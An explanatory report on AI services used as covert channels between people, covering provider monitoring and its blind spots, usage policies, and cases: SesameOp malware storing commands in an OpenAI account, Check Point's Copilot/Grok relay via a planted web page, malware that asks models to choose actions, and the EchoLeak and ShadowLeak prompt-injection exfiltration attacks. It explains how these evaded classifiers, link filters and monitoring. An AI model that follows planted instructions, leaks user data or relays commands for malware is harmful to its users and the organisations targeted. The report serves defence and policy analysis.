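# Should AI services detect and refuse use as a channel between other people?

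## How an AI service comes to carry other people's messages

An AI service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a language model, which is a program that writes text in response to text, and the features a company builds around it, such as accounts, stored conversations, file uploads and web browsing. Most people use such a service for their own purposes, but one person can often retrieve what another has put in, so the service can also carry messages between them. Conduit use means passing information between parties through an AI service without the service detecting it. The information can be anything from a shopping list to a company's stolen files.

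"The service" covers both the model, which writes the answers, and the provider, the company that runs the model, keeps the records and can close an account. The two need separate names because either may lack information that the other has.

### Three forms

A relay takes a message from one party and delivers it to another. Two flatmates who share a chatbot login can use it this way without any skill. One leaves a note about the rent in an old conversation, and the other opens it that evening. Criminals can also use an AI service as a relay to control malware, which is software put on a computer to spy on its owner or do damage. Malware usually needs a command channel, the link through which it receives orders and returns stolen data. Security writers call this link command and control, or C2.

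A laundering layer changes a text or request so that its origin is no longer visible. Suppose an office worker wants to post an angry complaint unsigned but fears that the manager will recognize the style. The worker can ask a chatbot to rewrite the complaint in flat, neutral prose, which removes their turns of phrase.

A steganographic channel carries messages hidden inside ordinary-looking content, so that an observer does not know they exist. For example, a teenager might ask a chatbot for a birthday greeting that mentions a certain song, having agreed with a friend that the song means the party is on. A parent who reads the greeting would not notice the hidden message, whereas they could see that an encrypted message existed even if they could not read it.

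### Two senses of "unwitting"

In the birthday case, the model writes the greeting and gives no sign of detecting what it is for. Because the text is part of the conversation, a model better at detecting such uses could in principle catch some of them.

The flatmates' note, by contrast, reaches its reader because the provider stores old conversations and shows them to whoever logs in, though the model may also reply to it. Here the provider is the one who does not know about the use. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that used an OpenAI programming interface as "a storage or relay mechanism" for its orders. Training a model to refuse does little about messages that are only stored.

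AI services also carry messages openly all day. A user pastes in a grandmother's letter and asks for a translation. An assistant summarises a colleague's email, or tells one member of a group chat what another said an hour ago. In each case one person's words reach another through the machine, by the same steps as in the suspicious cases. The line between the two kinds of case isn't sharp. Someone who pastes in a landlord's letter without saying whose it is, and sends the translation to a cousin, fits the definition of conduit use exactly and harms nobody. The office worker may have excellent reasons for staying anonymous. Conduit use is therefore not wrong in itself, and a detector that found every instance of it would still have to sort the harmful from the harmless. Much of that sorting depends on what a model should do with text that its user only wants transformed. OpenAI has a written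 rule on this, which is best discussed with the translation cases.

### Where somebody might notice

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes the safeguards around one of the company's recent models, lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection afterwards. These are the places inside a service where conduit use might be detected. It could also be detected outside the service, on the network the traffic comes from.

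**The model, within one conversation.** The model has the full text and can take account of its meaning, so it is the best placed of the four to catch a request whose wording reveals its purpose. It has very little other information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, states that when a developer builds on OpenAI's programming interface, the model has no way to determine whether a separate end user exists or how its answers relate to what that person sees. The developer may also insert earlier "replies" that the model never wrote, and in a very long ChatGPT conversation the model can no longer see the oldest part. OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but the limit comes from how the interface works, so new wording does not remove it. A model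 can ask who the text is for, but it cannot check the answer.

A **classifier** is an automatic program that scores a conversation or account for signs of misuse. It takes little enough computing to run over everything. Google Cloud, which rents out Google's models and other companies', runs classifiers on its customers' use of them. If a classifier finds something suspicious in the use of one of Google's ordinary models, Google may log the prompts and have an employee look at them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025), which describes Anthropic's own monitoring, points out that a classifier of single interactions reduces each one to a number, and that some harms exist only in the aggregate. Its example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or one of thousands of clicks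 in a scheme to defraud advertisers. A relay is similar because each message looks unremarkable on its own, while the regular exchange of messages would arouse suspicion.

Sumers and colleagues built their system to see such totals. A language model first condenses each exchange into a summary of what the user wanted and what happened as a result. An exchange may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its summary to a few hundred. A second pass reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and produces a report that grades the possible harm and cites particular exchanges. If a human reviewer finds the report worrying, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. When Anthropic's staff checked summaries against the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding about harm. Those figures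 don't measure how much misuse the system finds, and the team says the quality of the second-stage reports is harder to measure.

The method's design leaves two gaps in detecting conduit use. It usually examines one user at a time, so two people who pass messages between separate accounts would appear in two separate reports. Another Anthropic system, Clio, groups interactions across many users, but it is designed to show broad patterns. The second gap is that a summary keeps the gist, which is the innocent part of a steganographic message, so a birthday greeting with a hidden message could be accurately summarized as "User asked for a birthday greeting."

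Reviewing an account also requires stored records of its use. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts, context and answers from its Gemini programming interface for 55 days. On Google Cloud, the limit is 90 days for prompts logged after a classifier raises a flag, though customers on a separate master agreement are exempt from that logging by default. For the powerful Anthropic and OpenAI models it designates "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses and keeps them for up to 30 days, unless the customer has obtained an exemption.

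Businesses with confidential material pushed back against this in 2026. Many had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. On 9 June, an Anthropic rule took effect that overrode these agreements for its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September Anthropic was backing away from the rule and OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without keeping the text. Anthropic's substitute lets the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage. When the automatic system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. That suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, but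 it is less useful when the customer is the one passing the messages.

**The network outside the service.** A company whose computers connect to an AI service can see which machine made the connection, when, and how much data went each way, but encryption normally hides the rest. MITRE's *AI Service API*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, explains that attackers like to send commands through AI services because the commands blend in with normal traffic to a service the victim already uses. MITRE's *AI Service Web Interface* covers malware that uses an assistant's public web page instead. If that page requires no login, there is no account to review or access key to cancel, so defenders have to look for automated browsers, odd prompts and odd web addresses, some of which only the provider can see. The company's network administrators do know their own machines better than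 the provider does. They would find it strange if a payroll server started conversing with a chatbot at three in the morning, while OpenAI would see nothing unusual. But they can't detect the office worker's complaint or the teenager's greeting, because the network shows only an ordinary visit to a chatbot.

### What a provider can do about it

Refusing a single request is a mild response, but some responses are milder. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation when a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the answer altogether. A stronger response is to restrict a feature or slow an account down. Google says that it may email a developer to ask about the activity, limit use, suspend access temporarily, and as a last resort close access to other Google services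 too. For ordinary Gemini users, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, says that repeated violations can lead to restrictions on their whole Google account. That is a heavy penalty for a mistaken flag if the person keeps their email and photographs there.

The last response is to report the user to an outside body. Providers do this on a large scale in one field, child abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from comparing files with a list of known images. No such list exists for conduit use, because a relayed message can have any content.

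Each of these responses can go wrong through a false alarm, where the detector flags an innocent case, or a miss, where it lets a guilty one through. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags. With a given detector, a provider can usually reduce misses only by lowering the score at which a case counts as suspicious, which causes more false alarms. When the thing sought is rare, even a low false alarm rate leaves many people wrongly accused. The discussion of hidden messages, where this problem is most severe, includes the arithmetic.

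Anthropic's figures give some idea of the scale. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* put the total for the previous half-year at 1.45 million. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, which is about a tenth of the appeals and under half a percent of the bans. Neither fraction is the false alarm rate, because calculating that would require the number of innocent accounts Anthropic examined. Nobody knows how many wrongly banned people opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing. There is also no figure for missed violations, since a provider cannot count what it did not notice.

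### What the usage policies forbid

None of the three large providers' rules mentions using the service as a channel between other people. The rules instead define the uses they cover by purpose. The current texts are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November; Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November according to *Anthropic API usage policy* from ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents; and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

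A relay for malware breaks all three companies' policies, because each bans malware or malicious cyber activity in general. Anthropic also bans developing tools to manage botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The clause in its policy that mentions a "proxy" concerns people who resell access to Claude. OpenAI similarly requires prior approval for any intermediary platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. Both clauses restrict who can use the model and don't address whose messages go through it. The flatmates are in clearer breach than many cleverer users would be, because Anthropic's consumer terms forbid sharing a login or making an account available to anyone else, whatever they write there.

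Anthropic's rules come closest to forbidding laundering. They bar users from concealing who sponsors a message meant to sway the public or officials, spreading content through seemingly independent outlets to hide a common source, and inventing personas that mislead people about where a text came from. OpenAI broadly bans deceit and impersonation. Google forbids passing off generated text as purely human work to deceive people. The office worker who removes the personal style from a true complaint, without posing as any particular person, seems to break none of these rules.

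None of the three providers mentions hidden messages in its policy. Each has some form of rule against getting around its safeguards. That rule would cover a message hidden to get past the provider's own filters, but not one hidden from a parent, an employer or the police.

There is a decent case for writing the rules this way. A ban on carrying messages for others would cover the grandmother's letter, and a provider that enforced it would have to ask millions of people whose words they were pasting. The drawback is that a provider may see a pattern that looks like a relay and be unable to tell what it is for. The pattern itself breaks no rule, so the provider must either guess at the purpose or leave the account alone.

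Whether AI services should detect and refuse conduit use breaks down into four questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Can the service detect conduit use from the information available at each of the four vantage points? May it look for such use, when that means reading or keeping what people wrote in confidence? Should it refuse, if the sender can go elsewhere and an innocent user is left unable to get a letter translated? And is the sender, the provider, or nobody responsible when a carried message does harm? The law has often allowed the answer to be nobody when the company is a "mere conduit", which only transmits what others send.

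## SesameOp: malware that left its messages in an OpenAI account

In July 2025, Microsoft investigators were examining a network that intruders had been in for several months. They searched the programming tools on the victim's machines for files that didn't belong. They found a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely, and named it SesameOp. The backdoor fetched its commands from an OpenAI account. Microsoft published its analysis that November without naming the victim or the intruders. It concluded that the intruders wanted to stay in the network for a long time to spy.

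### How the messages travelled

OpenAI's Assistants interface let developers build custom assistants on OpenAI's models. Each assistant's instructions, files and conversations were stored on OpenAI's servers, and the developer's program could fetch them. To use the interface, a program had to send a key, a long password that identified the account.

The intruders used this storage to pass messages, so their operator and the victim's machine never had to contact each other directly. The operator left an encrypted command in the account. The malware on the victim's machine connected to OpenAI with the account's key, collected the command, deleted the stored copy and carried the command out. It then encrypted the result and left it in the same account for the operator to collect. When the operator had no command to give, a note in the account set how long the malware waited before checking again.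 Each infected machine had its own section of the storage, labelled with the machine's name.

The intruders used the interface as OpenAI had built it. Microsoft stresses that they exploited no vulnerability or faulty setting, so OpenAI had no bug to fix. It could remove the storage feature or find the people misusing it.

### Nothing for a model to refuse

A joint investigation by Microsoft and OpenAI found that the account had made "limited API calls" and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models or services. The malware's main component had "OpenAIAgent" in its file name, but it never ran a model. The Assistants interface had separate requests for storing a message and for having a model answer it, and the malware made only storage requests. Because no model read the orders, better training could not have led a model to refuse them.

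Running a model on the messages would hardly have helped. The model would have received scrambled text with no visible purpose, and even if it had declined to respond, the malware could still have collected the message from storage.

A case that OpenAI reported in October 2025 went differently because the users were talking to the model. OpenAI (2025) found ChatGPT accounts whose owners were trying to develop malware, including programs to steal passwords and evade detection. It linked the owners to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing them post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. According to IT Brew (2025), the models refused clearly malicious requests with no legitimate use, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

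The ban could draw on more evidence than the refusals could. A model refuses based on what it reads in one conversation, and the user can rephrase the request and try again. The model also has to accept requests that an honest programmer might make, even when a criminal is making them. A provider enforcing its rules against an account can use records from many conversations or a tip from outside, and it can act months after the event. With SesameOp, only enforcement against the account was possible.

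### An old method in a new place

Malware has long collected its orders from ordinary online accounts. In the late 2010s, a version of ComRAT, spyware that researchers attribute to the Russian hacking group Turla, picked up commands from a Gmail inbox. File-storage services also attract attackers. OpenAI investigated a group of ChatGPT users who were drafting phishing emails in Korean and experimenting with pCloud, file.io, Google Drive and GitHub, a site where programmers keep code. OpenAI thought they might have been using such platforms to store malicious files for delivery, which is slightly different from using them to pass orders.

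SesameOp resembles these cases more than it does a conversation with a chatbot. The messages probably passed unnoticed more easily because OpenAI also runs language models. An employer can easily block personal file-storage sites, but blocking OpenAI is much harder once the staff depend on it. Running language models made no difference to how the messages moved, though, so OpenAI's position was close to that of any company that stores customers' data. This report discusses those companies' legal duties alongside domain fronting and *Cox v. Sony*.

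### What OpenAI could have noticed

Reading the messages would have told OpenAI very little because they were encrypted. OpenAI scans images and files submitted to several of its interfaces for child abuse material, but scanning encrypted text doesn't reveal its meaning. The malware carried the key to decrypt its orders, so someone with both the malware and the stored messages could have read the orders. Before the investigation, neither OpenAI, which had the messages, nor the victim, which had the malware, had both. The stolen results were better protected, because the malware had a key to encrypt them but, as far as Microsoft describes, none to decrypt them.

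That leaves account-level signals, meaning how an account behaves over time. SesameOp's account would have shown several, though each has innocent explanations. OpenAI has not published what it looks for, so the signals below are illustrations.

| Sign in the account | What OpenAI must look at | An honest customer with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text that looks random | The text, though a program can test for randomness without understanding it | A clinic's software that encrypts notes before uploading them |
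| Storage calls but no model runs | Counts of each type of call | A developer copying old conversations to another system |
| Repeated checks for new messages | Times of calls | A chat app that refreshes its screen |
| Messages read once and then deleted | Records of reading and deletion | An app that clears up after each session for privacy |
| A compartment for each machine | Names of the compartments | A firm that keeps separate files for each office computer |

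OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* contains a sample program that reads every message in a stored conversation and copies it into the replacement system, without requesting a response from a model. Honest customers had good reason to run something like it in the months before OpenAI closed the old interface.

The signs are more suspicious together, because few people would have an honest reason to fill an AI company's storage with text that no model can read, never run a model, and delete each message as soon as a distant machine has fetched it. A detector that required all of these signs would flag far fewer innocent accounts than one that reacted to random-looking text. How many it would still flag is unknown, because OpenAI has not published a count of accounts that fit the pattern. The intruders could also have easily evaded such a detector by sending the model a harmless question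 every day.

The low volume of calls also makes the channel hard to detect. An account that makes a few calls and spends almost nothing looks like an abandoned hobby project, and a provider has little commercial reason to study it. The operator could tell the malware to wait, so the calls may not have come at regular intervals.

A provider could respond to a weak sign of misuse by asking the account holder what the account is for. An honest developer can usually answer, and an intruder may well abandon the account. This is much gentler than suspending the key without warning, which could break a working product for everyone who uses it. But someone has to read the replies, and a practised liar will have a plausible answer ready.

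Most of these checks don't require a person to read messages, and they require OpenAI to keep little more data than it already does. A message store has to keep messages to work, so customers who use one have asked OpenAI to keep them. By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if it needs to protect its services or other people. Zero data retention keeps a customer's content out of those logs, but the storage features may still hold it.

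The 30-day limit matters more for reconstructing what happened. The intruders had been inside the network for months, so logs kept for the default period would have covered only the last part of the intrusion. Under its rules for the Assistants interface, OpenAI kept items for 30 days after a customer deleted them, and indefinitely if nobody did. Orders that the malware had collected and deleted in the spring would probably have been gone by July, but results might have survived if the operator had neglected to delete them.

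### What the victim could have noticed

Microsoft's team found the backdoor on the victim's machines while responding to a break-in, then passed its findings to OpenAI. The malware contained the account's key, so a copy of the program was enough to identify the account. Microsoft mentions no earlier warning from OpenAI.

Splunk, which sells security monitoring, explains in its *Analytics Story* guide that SesameOp's connections resemble normal use of an AI service and easily evade standard network detection. Splunk's checks for the malware include one for programs running from suspicious locations on a computer.

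Microsoft published a search that combines the two kinds of evidence. It lists every program on a company's machines that has contacted OpenAI's programming interface, with the number of machines and days involved. The search doesn't open any messages, but it needs monitoring software on each machine because network traffic doesn't usually reveal which program made a connection.

The list is more useful at some companies than at others. At an accounting firm where nobody has connected any software to OpenAI, even a single entry is worth investigating. At a software company the list could be long, and SesameOp could easily have gone unnoticed in it. The intruders had tampered with utilities belonging to Visual Studio, Microsoft's suite of programming tools, and Field Effect's *SesameOp malware uses OpenAI API for covert command and control* (2025) mentions a fake version of its debugger, a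 tool for finding faults in code. Programmers now use AI so much that a coding tool contacting OpenAI looks quite normal, so an administrator would have to know which tools are supposed to do it.

Even so, the victim had better evidence than OpenAI. It could compare a program with the genuine version and ask its programmers whether they had installed it. It was also examining its own property, which raises fewer objections than OpenAI searching all its customers' stored messages to find one intruder.

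### Closing the account

OpenAI disabled one key and the account behind it. The key was built into the malware, so any other copy using it would have stopped receiving orders at the same time, even on machines Microsoft had never seen. OpenAI could do this without deciding whether the messages were harmful, because Microsoft had already shown what they were for. The intruders could still open a new account and plant a new copy if they had another way into a network.

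The labelled compartments may also have been useful as evidence, because they amounted to a list of the machines that had connected to the account. A provider that examined such a list before deleting it might be able to warn other victims. Microsoft does not say whether there were other victims.

SecurityWeek's *SesameOp Malware Abuses OpenAI API* describes the account as the attacker's own, while Microsoft says only that the intruders are believed to have used it. If they had stolen a customer's key, closing the account would have harmed that customer too, but the account had almost no other activity, which makes theft unlikely.

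OpenAI shut down the Assistants interface on 26 August 2026, as planned, so any surviving copy of SesameOp now has nothing to connect to. OpenAI was replacing the interface with a simpler one, not responding to the attack. In its guide, OpenAI gives convenience, performance and new features as the reasons for moving.

The replacement still stores conversations on OpenAI's servers, and it can hold more kinds of data than the old one. One change would hinder a direct copy of SesameOp: the malware automatically created new assistants to announce its results, whereas developers had to create the replacements for assistants by hand on OpenAI's website. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring records for stored conversations until someone deletes the conversations, instead of for up to 30 days. This gives its investigators a longer history to work with, but people can still use the service to pass messages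 as long as it stores them and returns them to whoever holds the key.

### Later malware that consults the model

Several malicious programs that researchers described in the autumn of 2026 use AI services for decisions instead of storage. CLOSEDQUORUM queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before it chooses its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Arghire's *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (2026) reported that the x47.c botnet has xAI's Grok choose from a fixed list of actions to help it stay on infected machines. It is harder to establish whether anyone has copied SesameOp's use of an AI service for storage, because a provider would have little to find unless a victim found the program first. Researchers have also shown, with Copilot and Grok, that malware can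 relay messages through a browsing assistant, which is a separate technique.

When a program consults a model, the model can refuse its requests. Neely (2026), a technology adviser, discusses one such program, CLOSEDQUORUM, in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, and argues that refusals, request limits and account controls could all interrupt it. The security researchers at Cisco Talos who analysed the program had not confirmed that anyone had deployed it, and the public sample contained dummy login details. Any single refusal would also have less effect because the program tallies answers from several models and can carry on without one of them.

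Closing accounts may also become harder. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that NIK C2, another malware framework, can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys when it needs to query a model. There may then be no attacker's account to close. OpenAI would see requests from a paying customer's key, perhaps among thousands of genuine ones, and disabling the key would also cut off the victim's own software.

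## Copilot and Grok as relays for malware

OpenAI could cut off SesameOp because the malware depended on one account. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point showed that malware could exchange messages through an AI service without an account. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) describes the test, which used Microsoft's assistant Copilot and xAI's assistant Grok. The researchers acted as both intruder and victim. Check Point had not seen anyone use the technique in a real campaign, according to its shorter companion article, *using ai for covert command and control channels*.

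The researchers wrote a program to stand in for malware and set up a website, supposedly for fans of Siamese cats, to stand in for the intruder's server. The program collected basic facts about its computer, opened the assistant's public web page and requested a summary of a page on the cat site. The request included the facts, so the assistant sent them to the researchers when it fetched the page. The page contained a command, which the assistant included in its answer and the program carried out. The command only opened the Windows calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an outsider can run programs on a machine.

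If a real intruder did this, the victim's network administrators would see a computer visiting Copilot or Grok. They wouldn't see a visit to the cat site, because the assistant would make that visit from its own servers. Many companies block known malicious websites, but that wouldn't help here. The intruder would still need another way to get the malware onto the computer.

Unlike in the SesameOp case, a model processed every request, fetched the page and wrote the reply, so Copilot and Grok had a chance to refuse.

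### The two features behind it

The researchers looked for AI assistants that visitors could use without logging in and that would fetch whatever web page a visitor named. Copilot and Grok both qualified. They placed minor limits on which addresses they would fetch, but they accepted an ordinary, newly registered website.

Each feature has good uses. Someone worried about a rash can ask about it without tying the question to their name, and someone sent a link to a forty-page planning notice can paste in the link and get the main points.

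The problem comes from combining web fetching with anonymous access. Fetching connected the assistant to the researchers' server, and anonymous access meant the provider couldn't respond in the usual way, by closing an account or cancelling a key.

The provider could block other things, though none works as well. It could refuse connections from the infected computer's internet address, but everybody in the victim's office may share that address. It could also stop its assistant from visiting the cat site, which would cut off every infected machine that relied on the site, much as closing the account did with SesameOp, until the intruder switched to another site. The provider would first have to learn which site to block, probably from a victim who had found the malware.

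The basic idea was about three years old by then. *RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023) presented a proof of concept in which ChatGPT passed commands from an attacker's server to a victim's computer. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program that secretly gives an outsider control of a machine.) The method relied on plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT reach other websites and services. OpenAI offered plugins to paying subscribers and withdrew them in 2024. By 2026 web fetching was a standard part of an assistant, and Copilot and Grok offered it to visitors who had neither paid nor logged in.

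### What the assistants recognised

Some services tried to block a request or remove its data when the researchers made it too obvious that the data was malicious or sensitive. Those checks failed when the data was unreadable, and both assistants fetched the page and returned the command. Check Point Research doesn't report how many requests the services blocked, so the test doesn't show how often the checks would stop a less careful intruder.

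Links to shared documents and newsletter articles often contain long strings of random-looking characters, and people paste such links into assistants all the time. A provider that treated unreadable text as suspicious in itself, and so rejected these links, would fail many users to stop a rare intruder.

The assistants' handling of the incoming command is harder for Microsoft and xAI to excuse, because the command came back in readable form. A model that can summarise a page about cat breeds ought to be able to detect that a Windows command doesn't belong there, but both assistants repeated it. A rule against repeating any command from a web page would be a bad one, since people who are fixing a computer often want those commands. A model could consider how well the command fits the page, which would catch a clumsy attempt, but a real intruder could disguise the reply too.

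Defences against prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes planted instructions for its user's wishes, wouldn't have helped much either. The assistants were following a request from their actual user, which was a program.

### What Microsoft and xAI changed

The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft and xAI. According to Check Point, Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages. Check Point's article mentions no change by xAI. Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), a post on a small blog, reported that Microsoft had not specified what it changed and that xAI had not commented publicly on changes to Grok. The post appeared three days after the research, so xAI may have acted later.

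Microsoft has a decent reason to withhold the details, because intruders would read them too. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether the company closed the route or only blocked the version the researchers demonstrated. The researchers class the problem as abuse of a service rather than a bug in its code. An assistant that fetches pages for strangers is working as its makers intended, so a lasting fix probably means taking something away from users.

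Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, can set a policy on web search, and Microsoft recommended in a July 2026 notice that they review it. The policy covers only that product, so malware on an office computer could still open the free public site, which the researchers tested, unless the company blocked that site too.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it stops | Whom it inconveniences | What the provider must read or keep |
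|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring a login | Anonymous relays | People who want to ask something without giving their name | No messages, but a record that ties use to an account |
| Limiting which pages the assistant fetches | Deliveries to a site the intruder has just set up | Anyone with a link to a new or obscure page | The addresses of the pages |
| Rate limits | Large transfers and frequent checks for orders | Heavy users, and offices whose staff share an internet address | Counts of requests |
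| Refusal by the model | Requests whose wording or content gives them away | People with odd but innocent requests | The whole request, which the model has to process anyway |

Check Point Research urges providers to require logins and to tighten web fetching. A login would not keep a determined intruder out, as SesameOp's months of undisturbed use show, but it would let the provider close the channel once someone had found it. It would also link each account's activity, so the provider could see when a hundred requests for the same page came from one account. But a login requirement would put people with good reason to stay anonymous at risk, because the provider would then hold a record that a court could demand or a thief could steal.

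Limits on fetching apply at the point where the data leaves. One version would have the assistant answer from a search engine's stored copy of a page and never visit the site, so the site's owner would receive nothing. Users would sometimes get outdated information, and the assistant couldn't read pages that the search engine had never copied.

Rate limits would have done little to hinder a channel as quiet as SesameOp's, but they have some effect when combined with other checks. The researchers expected crude automation to run into rate limits, CAPTCHAs and behavioural checks, so they made their program resemble an ordinary visitor.

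Of the four, refusal intrudes least on privacy. The model has to process the text anyway to answer it, and no employee has to see or store it. But refusing an anonymous visitor has no lasting effect, because the program can open a new conversation a moment later and the provider may have nothing to connect the two.

The relay needed both anonymous access and web fetching, so a provider could break it by withholding either one. The least disruptive way is probably to let anonymous visitors chat but require a login before the assistant fetches an address they supply. The person with the rash could still ask about it anonymously, but the person with the planning notice would have to log in or paste in the text. The provider wouldn't have to inspect any messages, and the intruder would again need an account that somebody could close. The change would inconvenience anonymous visitors who paste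 in links, and only Microsoft and xAI can count how many do.

The researchers also want companies to treat AI services as a likely route for stolen data to leave their networks, and to watch for automated or unusual use. Monitoring the timing and volume of connections is fairly unobtrusive. Check Point goes further and recommends its own product, which inspects the traffic between a company and AI services. Check Point has a commercial interest in that advice. An employer who follows it may read what employees ask a chatbot about their health.

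### Carriers and advisers

In the cat-site test, the intruder used the assistant only to deliver data, so it didn't matter whether the model could interpret it. Other malware uses a model for advice, which is useful only if the model can interpret the request. The model can therefore assess the request, and refusing it denies the intruder the advice.

CLOSEDQUORUM, the program that polls several models before it acts, is the clearest example. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as malware that steals login details and cryptocurrency wallets and needs no further human orders once it is running. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) explains that each model receives a fixed list of actions: steal data, inject code into another program, or make the malware permanent on the machine. If the vote is tied, DeepSeek's choice decides the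 action.

A model shown that menu has far better grounds for refusing than Copilot had when shown a page about cats. One refusal would not stop the malware, though. Fetterman explains in Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) that if all the models fail, the malware waits and tries again. Refusals from all four would therefore stall it, but if only the three strictest refused, the most permissive one would still direct it.

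Nobody has shown how the four models would respond, and Fetterman did not observe a complete run. Neely notes that a provider also has to distinguish misuse from legitimate security work. A firm testing its own defences might send a model much the same menu.

Each provider would also receive only its own share of the questions. The victim is better placed to detect the malware, because it can see one program both contacting several AI services and tampering with stored passwords. Plenty of legitimate software contacts several AI services, and Decipher reports that the researchers advise looking for the combination of the two behaviors, which does not require reading prompts.

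NIK C2 differs in that a person remains in charge. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reports an active server for the malware and concludes, with moderate confidence, that the malware is fully functional. The operator sends orders through the intruder's own servers, so OpenAI does not carry the commands. The operator can also send a prompt through the infected computer to an OpenAI model, for instance to analyze data stolen from that computer, and the malware returns the answer.

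How much the model could detect depends on the material. A request to pick the bank logins out of a day's keystrokes strongly suggests theft, but a request to summarise fifty emails looks like office work, and the text may contain no sign that a thief sent it. The account may also be misleading, since the malware can use the victim's own key.

One assistant can both carry messages for malware and advise it. Grok carried messages in the cat-site test, and it advises the x47.c botnet that Arghire described. Check Point Research warns that malware could request advice through the same anonymous web page it uses to pass messages. The model could then read the request and refuse it, but the provider would again have no account to close.

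Intruders whose requests keep being refused can also run their own model, either on a server they control or inside the malware, where no provider sees the requests. The researchers expect most to avoid the second option because it makes the malware much larger. So far, few intruders seem to have felt the need for AI at all. According to TechSpot, Fetterman had expected malware that uses AI to boom after the first documented case in July 2025, but a year later he could find only about nine named families, some of them research demonstrations. A new search tool has since found about 20 more samples. In February 2026, Check Point Research considered such malware largely experimental and thought that ordinary fixed rules could often do the same job. If so, an intruder whose requests a model refuses may lose very little by going back to fixed rules.

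## EchoLeak: an assistant made to carry out its own user's data

In the cat-site test, the program trying to get the data delivered was the assistant's own user. An outsider can also get an assistant to hand over the user's data without the user knowing. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft they had found a way to do this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which businesses connect to their email and files. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and public vulnerability catalogues list it as CVE-2025-32711. The attack is a form of prompt injection in which a stranger plants the instructions in an email.

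### How the data got out

When someone asks Copilot a question, it searches the company's emails and documents for relevant material and passes that material to the model with the question. Anyone can email the company, so Copilot may also retrieve a message from an outsider who can't open the company's files.

The researchers sent an email containing instructions for the model. When the user later asked Copilot something, it retrieved the email alongside internal material. The model followed the instructions and put some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The app displaying the answer, Outlook or Teams, loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the data out.

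For the attack to work, the user only had to use Copilot in the ordinary way. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, and Aim Labs believed it was the first against an AI system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw that let a phishing email make Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the user then had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

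Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), describes how the researchers got past three of Microsoft's existing defences against this kind of attack. A classifier that checks incoming text for prompt injection missed the email. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed one form of link. The display program loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites, so the data left through Microsoft's own systems.

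Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the American government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, but a real theft would have looked much like Copilot displaying a picture from a Microsoft address, which few administrators would have investigated.

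ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT described in the same analysis, would have been even harder for the victim's company to notice. A researcher's email led ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to find sensitive data in a connected Gmail inbox and send it to an outside website. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have had no record of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

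### The user as victim

In EchoLeak, the user would have wanted Microsoft to interfere, because the attack made the assistant send out the user's own data. By contrast, the intruders behind SesameOp wanted their messages to get through, and an office worker who asks for an anonymous rewrite wants the same. A provider that interferes with either is acting against the person using the service, whether or not it has good reason.

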